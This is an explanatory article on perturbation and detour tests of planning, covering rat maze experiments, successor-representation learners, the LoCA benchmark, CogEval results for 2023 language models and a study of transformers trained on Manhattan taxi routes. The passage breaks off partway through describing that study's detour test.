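# Perturbation and Detour Tests of Planning in AI Agents

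## What is a perturbation test, and what is it meant to find out?

In a perturbation test, an experimenter watches an agent do a task under ordinary conditions, makes one controlled change, such as closing a road, and compares the agent's performance before and after. Psychologists were running such tests on rats around 1930, and AI researchers now run them on game-playing programs and on language models, the systems behind chatbots. The aim is to learn something about how the agent works internally that its success under ordinary conditions cannot show.

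Suppose two people walk from a hotel to a railway station every morning. One has memorised a list of turns (left, second right, over the bridge, left again), and the other has a street map. Both take the same streets and arrive on time, so nobody watching could tell which of them has the map. If the council then closes the bridge, the memorised list doesn't include an alternative, but the map shows another way across the river, if there is one.

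Edward Tolman, the Berkeley psychologist whose maze experiments gave this kind of test its classic form, made the same point about rats in 1948. He contrasted a narrow "strip map", which connects the animal's position to the goal by a single path, with a comprehensive map of a wider area. The differences, he wrote, "will appear only when the rat is later presented with some change". *Cognitive Maps in Bemazed Rats, and Humans*, from Mapping as Process, quotes the passage at length.

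### Agents, policies and world models

An agent is anything that takes in observations and picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a rat, a walker, a chess program, or a language model that can run commands on a computer. Its policy is the rule, learned or programmed, that it uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. Every agent has a policy. A walker's memorised list of directions is one, and it works well on most mornings. A plan is a sequence of actions the agent chooses in advance. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) defines planning in navigation as evaluating alternative sequences of actions to find the best way to a goal.

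To plan, an agent needs a world model, which is internal information it can use to choose actions. This information covers which states exist and how actions lead from one to another. A state is a situation, such as standing at the north end of a bridge. Some methods take less computation than planning with a full model. For example, an agent can store predictions of where it usually ends up, which is a middle case between habit and planning.

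World models also differ in how much they contain. Martinet and colleagues distinguish three kinds of spatial memory. Route memory stores each chain of places and actions separately. A topological map joins the routes into one graph, with places as points and connections as lines. A metric map adds distances and angles. A topological map is enough to get around a closed road if the alternative road is already on it. Cutting across unvisited ground also requires distances and angles, and Tolman's two best-known mazes differ in whether they require this extra information.

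A language-model agent may hold its map of the environment in any of four places. Training may have left it in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that usually stay fixed afterwards. Someone may have written it into the prompt, the text the model receives at the start. The agent may build it up in notes as it works. Or it may be in an outside search tool that the agent calls, such as a route planner. If the route planner finds the detour, the agent as a whole has passed the test, but the tester has learned almost nothing about the weights. Where the map is held also affects how it can be kept up to date. Weights fixed last year cannot contain a road closure from this morning, but a new line in the prompt or the notes can record it.

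### Kinds of change

The most useful way to sort perturbation tests is by what the experimenter changes.

| What changes | Example on the walk to the station | What the traveller must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | The bridge closes, or a new footpath opens | Find another way to the same place |
| Rewards | Fares rise at the main station, so a smaller one becomes the better choice | Pick a new goal and reach it by known streets |
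| Rules | A new law lets walkers cross main roads only at traffic lights | Apply the rule everywhere, including at untried crossings |
| Starting position | The walk begins at a friend's flat | Reach the station from a new place |
| Names and format | The council renames every street | Recognise the old layout under new labels |
| The agent's own actions | A crowd pushes the traveller into a side street | Get back on course in an unchanged town |

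Reward revaluation changes how much outcomes are worth without changing the routes to them. Transition revaluation changes where actions lead, while the outcomes keep their value.

It also matters whether the experimenter tells the agent about the change. An agent that is told about a closure only has to use the information, but one that isn't told has to notice the closure first, so its failure may be a failure to notice. Timing matters too, because an agent can make a fresh plan if the change comes before the start, but has to drop its existing plan if the change comes during execution. Rats face the harder version of both, since they can't be told that a path is closed and only find out when they run into the barrier.

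An environment change alters the world itself, for example by closing a road. A forced deviation leaves the world as it was and replaces some of the agent's actions, for example by pushing a traveller into a side street. Researchers did this to a model trained on taxi rides. Either can serve as a detour test, in which the agent must reach the same goal by another route, but they test different things. An environment change makes even an excellent world model wrong somewhere, so the agent has to correct the model before planning with it. After a forced deviation, the agent only has to act from a place where its own policy would seldom have taken it. If its model was correct before, it still is, so outdated information can't be the reason the agent gets lost.

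Passing also means something different in each case. An agent that recovers from forced deviations may only have a good stored response for every location, and it takes a change to the environment to expose that. In a town with an arrow on every corner pointing towards the station, a traveller who is repeatedly pushed into side streets can still reach the station by following the arrows, without a map or any planning. But if a bridge on the route closes, the arrows will still point to it.

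### The blocked-path maze of 1930

The maze that Tolman and Honzik described in 1930 had a short, a middle and a long path from a starting point to food. The short and middle paths joined before the food and shared their last stretch. Martinet and colleagues copied the schedule for a computer simulation. In their version, the animal goes once along each path on the first day and then makes nine free runs, by the end of which it should prefer the short path. On each of the next thirteen days, it makes two free runs and ten with a barrier that blocks only the short path. When it meets the barrier, it turns back and chooses between the middle and long paths. The middle path is the better choice because it is shorter, and the rats learned to take it.

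On day fifteen, the barrier moves to the stretch shared by the two shorter paths and stays there for seven runs. An animal that has only learned to take the middle path when it meets a barrier, after 130 runs in which that worked, will take the middle path again and get stuck. An animal that knows the two paths share this stretch should go straight to the long path. Tolman and Honzik's rats tended to do this.

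They called this insight and declared it "definitely proved" (Dewsbury, 2000, *Comparative cognition in the 1930s*). Gilhousen, Keller and Hill, and Kuo soon published studies in which they questioned whether the word was needed. Kuo, a former student of Tolman's, dismissed "insight" and its relatives as "lazy substitutes for a more careful laboratory analysis".

Martinet and colleagues gave 40 simulated rats a network that learned a graph of the maze and spread a signal backwards from the food. The barrier blocked the signal, so it reached the animal only along open paths, and the simulated rats chose the long path as the real ones had. Searching a simple graph is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, but the simulation doesn't show whether real rats did it that way. Singer, Abroms and Zentall (2006), in *Formation of a Simple Cognitive Map by Rats*, also point out that the animals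 had already run all three paths, so the test didn't require them to take a new one.

### The maze with radiating arms

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, tested whether rats would take a new path to food. If "this rat expects food at location L" means only that the hungry rat will run down the path on which it was trained, then Tolman's theory makes the same predictions as the rival stimulus-response theory, which holds that a rat learns only to make certain movements in certain circumstances. They therefore redefined the phrase so that a rat expects food at L if, when its usual path is blocked and others are open, it takes the one that points straight at L. Putting a perturbation test inside the definition of a mental term was bold but slightly risky, because a rat can satisfy the definition without anyone knowing how it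 does so.

Fifty-six female rats learned to cross a round table, enter a walled alley, turn left, then right, then right again, and run five feet to a food box. After only five full runs, the experimenters blocked the alley, removed the rest of the route and the food box, and fitted eighteen straight paths around the table at ten-degree intervals. Twelve paths were six feet long, and the six on the far left were shorter because the room was too small. Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been.

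Three rats made no choice within six minutes. Of the other 53, 19 (36%) ran to the end of path 6, compared with the four or five expected if they had chosen at random among the twelve long arms. Nine took path 1, at the right-hand edge. Only 9% took either of the two arms nearest the blocked alley, which a rat repeating its old response should have favoured. Tolman and colleagues thought the remaining rats would have found the shortcut (a newly available shorter route) with a few more days of training.

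### Explanations that need no map

The room's only light was a 5-watt bulb just behind the food box, and it stayed there during the test, so the rats may simply have run towards it. Tolman and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that the rats had faced the light head-on along the last stretch in training, whereas on path 6 it came from 50 degrees to the side. If the rats had treated the two views as similar enough, many should also have chosen paths 5 and 7, but only five rats took either.

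The argument also counts against the map explanation. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, describes a 1947 reply by Gentry, Brown and Kaplan, who argued that a rat using a map should sometimes have taken the neighbouring arms too, since they looked identical and pointed in almost the same direction. Neither explanation easily accounts for the sharp peak at path 6, and Kim raises the possibility that it was due to chance.

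Other features of the design could have biased the result. The trained route had two right turns and one left, so the rats may simply have learned to prefer turning right. Kim describes a 1967 experiment in which Young and colleagues closed the maze off from outside view and balanced the left and right turns, and the preference for right-hand arms disappeared. The scoring may also have affected the result. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, note that the experimenters excluded choices of the short left-hand arms and counted those rats' next choices instead.

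A bigger problem is that the result mostly fails to replicate. Gentry and colleagues copied the maze and procedure in 1947, but made all eighteen arms full length. In their test, 37.5% of the rats took one of the two arms beside the blocked alley, and none took path 6. Still none took it after nine extra training runs, which counts against Tolman's guess about training. Duvelle and Grieves collected 13 published studies, including the original, with 47 experiments on rats, monkeys and people. Subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in 17% of the experiments, favoured an arm next to the trained path in 32%, and showed no preference in 26%.

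People do not clearly do better. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, rebuilt the maze in virtual reality and had 60 volunteers walk the trained route seven times to find a packet of crisps. They then blocked the route and opened eighteen new corridors. Twenty people had a light near the goal in both training and test, as Tolman's rats did, and their median choice fell between paths 6 and 7. Another twenty had only even background lighting. Their median choice was path 9, right beside the blocked corridor, and only one person took path 6. For the last twenty, the light moved to the other side before the test. Few followed it, and their median choice was again path 9. The light therefore accounted for much of the first group's result, but as a landmark whose position mattered rather than as a simple lure.

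The study is more informative than another failed replication because it also asked people to draw a plan of the training maze afterwards. Most drew a fairly accurate one, and the groups did not differ in quality. They also pointed towards the goal about equally well, with average errors of 26 to 33 degrees. Wilson and Wilson conclude that people probably worked out the plan when asked for it and had not used it to choose a corridor, because the quality of a person's drawing had almost no correlation with that person's choice. This seems plausible but uncertain. On the five-point scale used to score the drawings, 62% got the same mark, so there was little variation to correlate with corridor choice. Many people also drew the final corridor too short, and anyone who relied on a map with that error would choose a corridor too close to the old path.

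Subjects that choose the arm beside a barrier seem more likely to be repeating a habit than trying to rejoin the blocked path. Duvelle and Grieves cite the psychologist David Olton's objection that the sensible response to a blocked path is to rejoin it further on, which a neighbouring arm might allow. Subjects doing this should prefer whichever neighbouring arm is more likely to meet the old route, but across the experiments they did not.

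These results don't show that rats lack maps, and other designs have given better results. Singer and colleagues trained rats in a covered three-arm maze with food at the ends of two arms, then blocked the usual ways into the side arms and opened new alleys from the middle goal box. When all the arms looked alike, the rats chose the correct alley 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. In a second experiment, one side arm was lined with metal and the other with wire mesh, though the rats couldn't see either lining from where they chose. This time 15 of 20 rats chose correctly on the first test. Those rats had also had extra training and a penalty for errors, so the linings may not be the only reason they did better.

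Chapuis, Durup and Thinus-Blanc (1987), in *The role of exploratory experience in a shortcut task by golden hamsters*, varied what hamsters could learn before being offered a shortcut. The hamsters first got to know two separate pairs of tables, each pair joined by a runway. Some then ran four times along a runway linking the two pairs. On the first test, 50% of the hamsters with this linking experience took a new direct path between two other tables, compared with 15% of those without it. Both groups faced the same kind of choice in the same room, so a cue near the goal cannot easily explain the difference. A general liking for new runways cannot easily explain it either, because few animals in either group took a new diagonal path that led elsewhere.

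## Which kinds of change separate planning from stored habits?

Arguments about Tolman's mazes often depended on what a rat without a map would have done. But in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error, each algorithm stores definite quantities, so researchers can work out in advance which changes it can handle. An algorithm that never plans can still pass some of the classic tests, so the results don't divide as neatly as the contrast between habits and maps suggests.

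### What three kinds of learner store

A value learner stores one number for each action in each state, an estimate of the total reward that will follow, and picks the action with the highest number. Researchers call this model-free learning, and it is the closest thing in AI to a habit. The number does not record where the action leads or why it led to reward.

A planner keeps a transition model, which records where each action leads from each state, and a separate list of rewards. To choose an action, it follows possible sequences of actions through the model and adds up their rewards. This approach, called model-based learning, takes more computation at the moment of choice than following a stored habit.

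A prediction learner falls in between. It has the same list of rewards, but instead of single steps it stores the expected number of future visits to each state, in a table called the successor representation. It calculates a state's value by multiplying the expected visits to each later state by the reward there and adding up the results, so it doesn't need to trace a route.

The same idea in symbols starts with r, the list of rewards, and T, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the agent moves from state i to state j under its current policy. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The values of all the states are then

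V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + …

where the terms give the reward in the present state, the expected reward one step later, and so on. *Reward Bases* takes r outside a bracket to get V = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r, or V = Mr for short. I is the identity matrix, which here counts the visit to the state the agent is already in. The bracket is a geometric series, so it adds up to

M = (I − γT)⁻¹

M(i, j) is the expected number of visits to j by an agent starting from i, with later visits counting for less. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the same definition and ties it to a particular policy. M therefore describes only where the agent's usual behaviour takes it.

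### A worked example with two swaps

Suppose a world has two paths, through states 1-3-5 and 2-4-6. State 5 holds a reward of 10, state 6 holds a reward of 1, and every run ends at one of them. Without discounting (γ = 1), an agent that starts at 1 expects one visit each to 1, 3 and 5, so row 1 of M is (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0). Row 2 is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1). Multiplying M by the rewards gives V(1) = 10 and V(2) = 1, so all three learners choose to start at 1.

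Now the experimenter swaps the two rewards and lets the agent discover the change by placing it only at states 3 and 4. The prediction learner corrects two entries in r and leaves M unchanged. Its values become V(1) = 1 and V(2) = 10, so it correctly switches to state 2, as does the planner. The value learner corrects its values for states 3 and 4, but it has not returned to states 1 or 2, so its values there are still 10 and 1, and it wrongly starts at state 1.

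Suppose instead that the rewards stay the same and the experimenter swaps the links, so that 3 leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5. Again the agent sees this only from 3 and 4. The prediction learner corrects rows 3 and 4 of M, but row 1 still contains a visit to state 5, which the agent can no longer reach from 1. V(1) is still 10, so the learner starts at 1 and collects a reward of 1. The planner combines the old link from 1 to 3 with the new link from 3 to 6, does the same for the other path, and picks 2.

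| Learner | What it stores | Start it picks after the reward swap | Start it picks after the link swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value learner | Total reward expected from each action | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |
| Prediction learner | Expected future visits, and rewards | 2 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| Planner | Single links, and rewards | 2 (right) | 2 (right) |

Success after reward revaluation therefore rules out a pure value learner but does not show that the agent plans. Transition revaluation is the stricter test here only because the agent never starts from 1 or 2 after the change. If it did, the prediction learner would begin to correct row 1 as soon as it walked from 1 to 3.

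A value learner can pass both tests, even the stricter one, without planning at the moment of choice if it replays enough old moves between runs. For example, it could replay its memory of moving from 1 to 3 and use the corrected information about 3 to update what it stores about 1. Whether to call this planning is partly a matter of definition, because a store of remembered moves is itself a simple transition model.

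### How people respond to the two swaps

In 2017, Ida Momennejad, a cognitive neuroscientist, and her colleagues gave people almost exactly this test. Participants watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. They then saw shorter sequences that began with the middle pictures, with either the rewards or the final pictures swapped. Finally, they rated which starting picture they preferred. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the same procedure and notes that researchers had traditionally used both swaps to measure model-based learning.

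The 2017 analysis covered 58 people, each of whom played eight games with a reward swap, eight with a link swap and four with no change. Preferences shifted towards the better start after both swaps, but significantly more after the reward swap. People also took longer to answer after a link swap. A value learner would not have shifted after either, a prediction learner would have shifted only after the reward swap, and a planner would have shifted equally after both. Mixing a value learner with a planner doesn't explain the difference between the swaps, since it weakens both responses by the same amount. A mix of a prediction learner and a planner fit the results well.

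A simpler explanation is that people plan but learn new links more slowly than new rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for links.

Momennejad's group addressed this explanation in a second experiment, in which 88 people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle. One condition, policy revaluation, changed only the rewards, which made a different action best in one of the middle rooms. A prediction learner fails here even though the links between rooms stay the same, because its stored predictions of future visits are based on how it acted in that room before. A planner that is only slow to learn links should do as well here as after any other change in rewards.

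People found policy revaluation about as hard as transition revaluation. The odds of switching to the better first move were about 2.2 times as high after ordinary reward revaluation as after transition revaluation, and about 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. This is good evidence that people store predictions several steps ahead, though they clearly do something else as well, since many switched even in the harder conditions. "The rewards changed" is therefore too loose a description of a test, because a tester also needs to know whether the best action changed at any point along the way.

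### Rats, people and programs in the same changing maze

De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, used a square arena of 100 removable sections with a hidden goal. They removed sections to leave gaps that forced detours, and put them back to create shortcuts. Nine rats ran through the real arena for chocolate milk, and 18 people walked through a virtual copy for money. All of them faced the same 25 layouts in the same order, with ten trials per layout. Each trial began from a different place and had a limit of 45 seconds.

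The researchers compared these runs with a value learner, a prediction learner and a planner. First they moved each program along the path that a rat or person had taken and calculated how likely the program was to make the same choices. The prediction learner best fit 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials, and the value learner fit worst overall. They then let the programs run freely. The planner reached the goal most often, while the value learner tended to stay in the same area when a barrier blocked its learned route.

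A prediction learner can do reasonably well here because, unlike in the worked example, it can walk through the new layout from several places and correct its table. The free runs also show that a success rate can mislead. People's overall success was closest to the planner's, but their choices along the way looked more like the prediction learner's, except during the first five trials on a new layout, when their paths were closer to the planner's. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that people fall back on methods that need less computation once they are doing well enough.

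The successor representation fit best among the three simple programs, but this does not prove that rats or people compute one. For example, the programs assumed that the shortest route is best, but a rat may prefer one that feels safe. The rats did spend more time than the people along the edge of the arena.

### The Local Change Adaptation test

*The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) turned reward revaluation into a standard test for reinforcement-learning programs. The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test needs a world with two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides, and has three phases.

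1. The agent trains all over the world until its learning settles. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2, so from most places the best policy is to head for T1.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now starts only in a small zone around T1, behind a one-way passage, so it can learn about the drop but cannot revisit anywhere else.
3. The agent trains all over the world again, with the reward at T1 still at 1. At intervals the experimenters pause its learning, start it roughly halfway between the end points, and record the fraction of runs in which it reaches T2 in time.

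LoCA regret adds up the agent's shortfall in phase 3. Each check adds (1 − f) times the number of training steps between checks, where f is the fraction of runs in which the agent reaches T2. The total measures how much extra training the agent needs, whereas ordinary regret measures lost reward. An ideal planner scores 0, because it has already worked out from what it learned about T1 that it should go to T2.

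In a small grid world, a planner that recalculated all its values at every step scored 0, even when the researchers slowed its learning tenfold or added irrelevant information to its observations. Sarsa, a standard value learner, scored 14.92, measured in thousands of training steps.

The same researchers also tried models that predict several steps ahead under the agent's current policy. With ordinary training and no earlier phases, looking further ahead reduced regret from 42.98 for a one-step model to 34.51 for a five-step model. In the LoCA test, it raised regret from 1.68 to 34.77. The agent learns in phase 1 to go to T1 from nearly everywhere, so its longer predictions have that habit built in. The same problem makes policy revaluation hard, and it should also cause a successor representation learned in phase 1 to fail, even though only a reward changes.

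The best-known program in the study was MuZero, which DeepMind built to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. On a task in which a weak car has to climb a hill, MuZero's best LoCA regret was 2.24, compared with 7.30 for Sarsa, a plain value learner. MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa, but its regret was still well above the ideal of 0. PlaNet, which also uses a learned model, never mastered the original task, so the test could not measure its ability to adapt.

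### What a LoCA score can show

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, argued that the size of the regret reveals little about model-based learning. Once phase 3 begins, the agent can see the whole world again, and nearly any reinforcement-learning program will recover. Better exploration or a better way of encoding observations can speed up the recovery without any planning. They therefore moved the decisive measurement to phase 2 and classified methods instead of scoring them. A method is adaptive if it gets close to the best possible return in both phase 1 and phase 2, and non-adaptive if it does so only in phase 1. A method that fails phase 1 is not classified.

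Three simple programs were tested on the new version. All three learned a model and did about equally well in phase 1, but only one adapted to the change. It used a one-step model and updated the values of states picked at random from the whole world. The second updated only the state it was in, so the change never affected its values for states outside the zone around T1. The third predicted two steps ahead and was stuck with its old policy. A program that adapts less can still earn more after a change. Sarsa earned more in phase 2 than the two programs that failed to adapt, because it kept walking to T1 and collecting 1, while they mostly wandered back and forth and collected nothing.

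Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and a newer program, DreamerV2, on a jointed arm that each program controlled from camera images. Both failed to adapt in phase 2 because of problems with the large store of past experience used to train their networks. When the researchers left the store alone, old records of a reward of 4 at T1 kept the predicted reward there too high. When they emptied it at the start of each phase, DreamerV2 learned the new reward at T1 correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else. A simpler program without a neural network adapted almost perfectly on the hill-climbing task, but its neural-network version did not. These results cover only the versions tested in 2020 and 2022, but they show that a program can plan with a learned model and still fail a test of planning because the model predicts the wrong rewards.

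A passing result also leaves open how the agent adapted. Van Seijen and colleagues accept that "similar behavior may be generated using very different internal processes". Wan and colleagues judge only whether a method adapts, although they still describe LoCA as a check on whether fast adaptation relies on planning with a learned model. The narrower judgement seems right, because zero regret shows only that learning about a change in one place altered the agent's behaviour in distant places without fresh experience there. Planning at the moment of choice can do that, but so can replaying old moves, as long as the old reward is no longer in the agent's memory.

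### CogEval and the language models of 2023

In 2023, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues rewrote these experiments as text in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. CogEval, their general procedure for testing mental abilities in language models, uses many versions of each task and repeated runs. They applied it to models including OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1, Google's Bard and Meta's LLaMA-13B.

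The tasks used six graphs, which the prompts presented as connected rooms, social ties or related objects. The simplest had the same shape as the worked example. A lobby led to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 led through room 3 to room 5, which held $10, and room 2 led through room 4 to room 6, which held $50. The other graphs were a small tree, a longer version of the two paths with some randomness in the moves, and three networks made of tightly connected clusters.

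The prompt described the world and then introduced a change. In reward revaluation, room 5 now held $100. In transition revaluation, room 3 now led to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. In the detour condition, the usual door to the best room was blocked and a new route to it appeared. In the shortcut condition, a new room 7 led straight from the lobby to room 6. Some detours and shortcuts also involved teleporting. The scores below are averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

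| Condition | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, find the most valuable path | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Reward revaluation | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Transition revaluation | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Policy revaluation | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Detour without teleporting | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Shortcut without teleporting | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

GPT-4's scores for the three kinds of revaluation can't support the conclusion that it is a prediction learner. The averages vary widely within most conditions, and the choice of graph affected success more than the choice of model or condition did. A more basic problem is that GPT-4 scored only 0.58 when nothing had changed, so its 0.55 on detours is little evidence that the blocked door caused its failures.

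The shortcut question also has a flaw. Room 2 still leads to the same $50 as the new room 7, and the published example asks which room leads to the most money without saying that a shorter route is better. If the scoring accepted only room 7, a model could reason correctly and still be marked wrong. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both rose to 1.00 on this condition when prompted to reason step by step, which suggests that the low scores did not come from an inability to find the path. The same kind of prompt didn't help GPT-4 with the teleporting shortcut, where it scored 0.54 without the prompt and 0.50 with it.

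The errors on the clustered graphs are more informative. Models invented connections, took needlessly long routes, or went in loops, even though they could list the real connections when asked. More than 20% of GPT-4's four-step plans included an invented move. When asked for the shortest path to a state one cluster away, it failed all 30 times at the least random setting and succeeded at most 10% of the time at the others.

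Size alone doesn't explain these failures, since the models did worse on the seven-room tree than on the twelve-room version of the two paths. Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the prompts for the simple graphs gave whole routes, which a model could copy with one correction, while those for the clustered graphs gave only single connections. They concluded that the models had no ready-made ability to plan. For 2023 models without added tools or special prompting, the clustered-graph results support that conclusion much better than the revaluation scores do. None of these scores should be assumed to hold for current systems.

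The text format also removes the conditions that made the original tests good at separating planning from stored predictions. People in the 2017 experiment built up their expectations gradually, then learned about the change in only one part of the world. A language model has the old description and the change together in its input, so it need not rely on outdated predictions. The question is then whether it works out long-range relations as it reads, or stores single links and joins them when a question requires it.

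Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested this directly in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, using 11 openly available models with up to about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In a typical prompt, Alice has a daughter, Beth, who has a daughter, Carol. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually infer the unstated relation between Alice and Carol, even when random strings of letters replaced the names.

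The researchers then replaced a model's internal activity for the second relationship with activity from a different prompt, in which Beth was Alice's mother. If the model had worked out Carol's relation to Alice while reading, this should have changed its answer. Mostly it did not, so the models seem to store single links and combine them when needed, as a planner does. In some conditions, especially with family trees, the answers shifted towards the other prompt, and Qin and colleagues don't know why. Their prompts contained only two links, so the finding doesn't show how reliably these models can search a large network.

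## What happened when a model trained on taxi rides was forced off its route?

The mazes, the LoCA test and the CogEval prompts all changed something in the environment. The best-known AI experiment with forced deviations, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), instead trained neural networks to give directions through Manhattan and then replaced some of the turns they chose. The networks were transformers, the type behind chatbots, but they learned only from lists of directions, not ordinary text.

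### Three ways to learn Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues started with a public record of New York taxi rides from early 2014, which gives each ride's pickup and drop-off points but not its route. They matched these points to a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each stretch between neighbouring intersections as one street. They then generated routes in three ways.

- **Shortest paths.** A standard algorithm found the shortest route from each pickup to each drop-off.
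- **Noisy shortest paths.** The researchers randomly lengthened the streets, as traffic might, and found the shortest routes again. They did this with 50 different sets of lengths.
- **Random walks.** Each route started at a random intersection and took random legal turns for up to 100 steps.

Each training example listed the start, the destination, the turns as compass directions (such as north or north-west) and an end marker. The networks had to predict the next item in this sequence. For each set of routes, the researchers trained a small and a large network and studied whichever did better on routes kept out of training.

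| Training routes | Number of routes | Parameters in the chosen network | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 89 million | Until it began to overfit |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.5 billion | 5 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.5 billion | 1 |

Under ordinary conditions, all three models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time for pairs of start and destination that were not in the training data. A route was valid if every turn was legal and the ride ended in the right place. Of the shortest-path model's routes, 97% were the shortest possible. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a fact from a model's internal activity, identified the taxi's current intersection at least 91% of the time in each model.

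### Why a legal next move is weak evidence

Researchers had often tested such networks by checking whether the next move they predicted was legal. All three taxi models scored almost 100% on this test. Vafa and colleagues use a simplified version of Connect-4 to show that a high score can mean little. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the columns are 1,000 rows deep, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

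Guessing doesn't work nearly as well in Manhattan, where a typical intersection has only two ways out. But many intersections allow the same turns, so a model that confuses two of them can still produce a legal next turn, and the mistake may only show up several blocks later.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model which allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible sequence must also allow exactly the legal routes. The proof applies only to models that are perfect on the next-move test, and the Connect-4 program shows that a model can be almost perfect on it without storing anything about the board.

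### Telling states apart by what can follow

The alternative tests treat the city as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite set of states and rules for which symbols are allowed in each state and which state each symbol leads to. Here the symbols are the compass directions and the end marker. Each state combines the taxi's current intersection with its destination, because the end marker is allowed only at the destination. There are about 21 million states.

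The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, implies that for any two states in the smallest automaton for a given set of legal sequences, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. That continuation may have to be several moves long. In one pair of Connect-4 boards from the paper, the same next moves are legal on both boards, and the shortest continuation that is legal on only one board has four moves. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves don't distinguish the two boards.

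Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into two measurements. Both count a continuation as accepted if the network assigns every move in it a probability above 0.01.

**Compression** measures whether a network treats two routes to the same state alike. Suppose two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner, one by going north and then east, the other by going east and then north. The same continuations are now legal for both. The test samples 30 continuations that the network accepts after the first route and checks whether it also accepts them after the second. The pair scores 0 if the network rejects any of them and 1 otherwise.

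**Distinction** measures whether a network treats different states differently. Suppose two taxis are on neighbouring corners. The first can legally go "east, east, north", but the second can't make the last move because there is no street north. A network with the right map should accept that continuation only for the first taxi. The test uses continuations that are legal from both corners until the last move. Distinction recall is the fraction of these true differences that the network reproduces. Distinction precision is the fraction of the differences in the network's output that are real.

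| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A perfect map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two shortest-path models do badly on everything, and they still do badly on distinction when the cutoff of 0.01 is changed. But the claim that the random-walk model fails to recognise half of all states depends a good deal on the cutoff. Its compression score is 0.16 with a cutoff of 0.1 and 0.79 with a cutoff of 0.0001, where its distinction scores are still 1.00 and 0.97. With a cutoff of 0.000001, compression rises to 0.99 but distinction recall falls to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues are right that no cutoff they tried gives perfect scores.

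They also adapted the two measurements to language models available in 2024, using a puzzle in which three people sit in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the full seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. Its compression score was 0.21, and the best score was 0.53, from a version of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5.

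### Drawing the map implied by the directions

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from each network's directions to see what the errors looked like. They kept the true intersections and asked for routes between 6,400 random pairs of them. As long as a route was legal, their reconstruction algorithm added the real streets it used. At an illegal turn, the algorithm added a nonexistent street, choosing the one that would make the longest stretch of the following directions valid. In the main version, an added nonexistent street could be at most half a mile long, and no intersection could have more than four streets leading out.

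The map from the random-walk model contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. Almost a third of that model's routes (1,987 of 6,400) could not be fitted into the map.

This procedure turns every wrong turn into a false street, so even a network with a perfect map would produce a messy drawing if it sometimes made mistakes. To test for this, the researchers took correct routes and mislabelled random turns in them, with errors as common as the network's own. The resulting map was much closer to the real one than the network's was. This is good evidence that random mistakes don't explain the network's messy map, though mistakes concentrated in certain kinds of ride still could.

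The random pairs were also harder than the ones in training, and the share of valid routes fell to between 65% and 80%. But when the researchers drew pairs the same way as in training, more than 95% of routes were valid and the maps still contained impossible streets.

### Forcing the taxi off its route

The detour test ran as follows.

1. The researchers gave a network a start and a destination that had not appeared together in training.
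2. The network proposed the next move it ranked highest.
3. With probability p, the researchers replaced that move. In the random version, they substituted a randomly chosen legal move. In the adversarial version, they substituted the legal move that the network ranked lowest.
4. The move that was actually made went into the sequence, and the network proposed the next one.
5. The ride counted as a success if the whole sequence was valid.

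After every replacement, they made sure that the taxi could still reach its destination within the limit of 100 moves.

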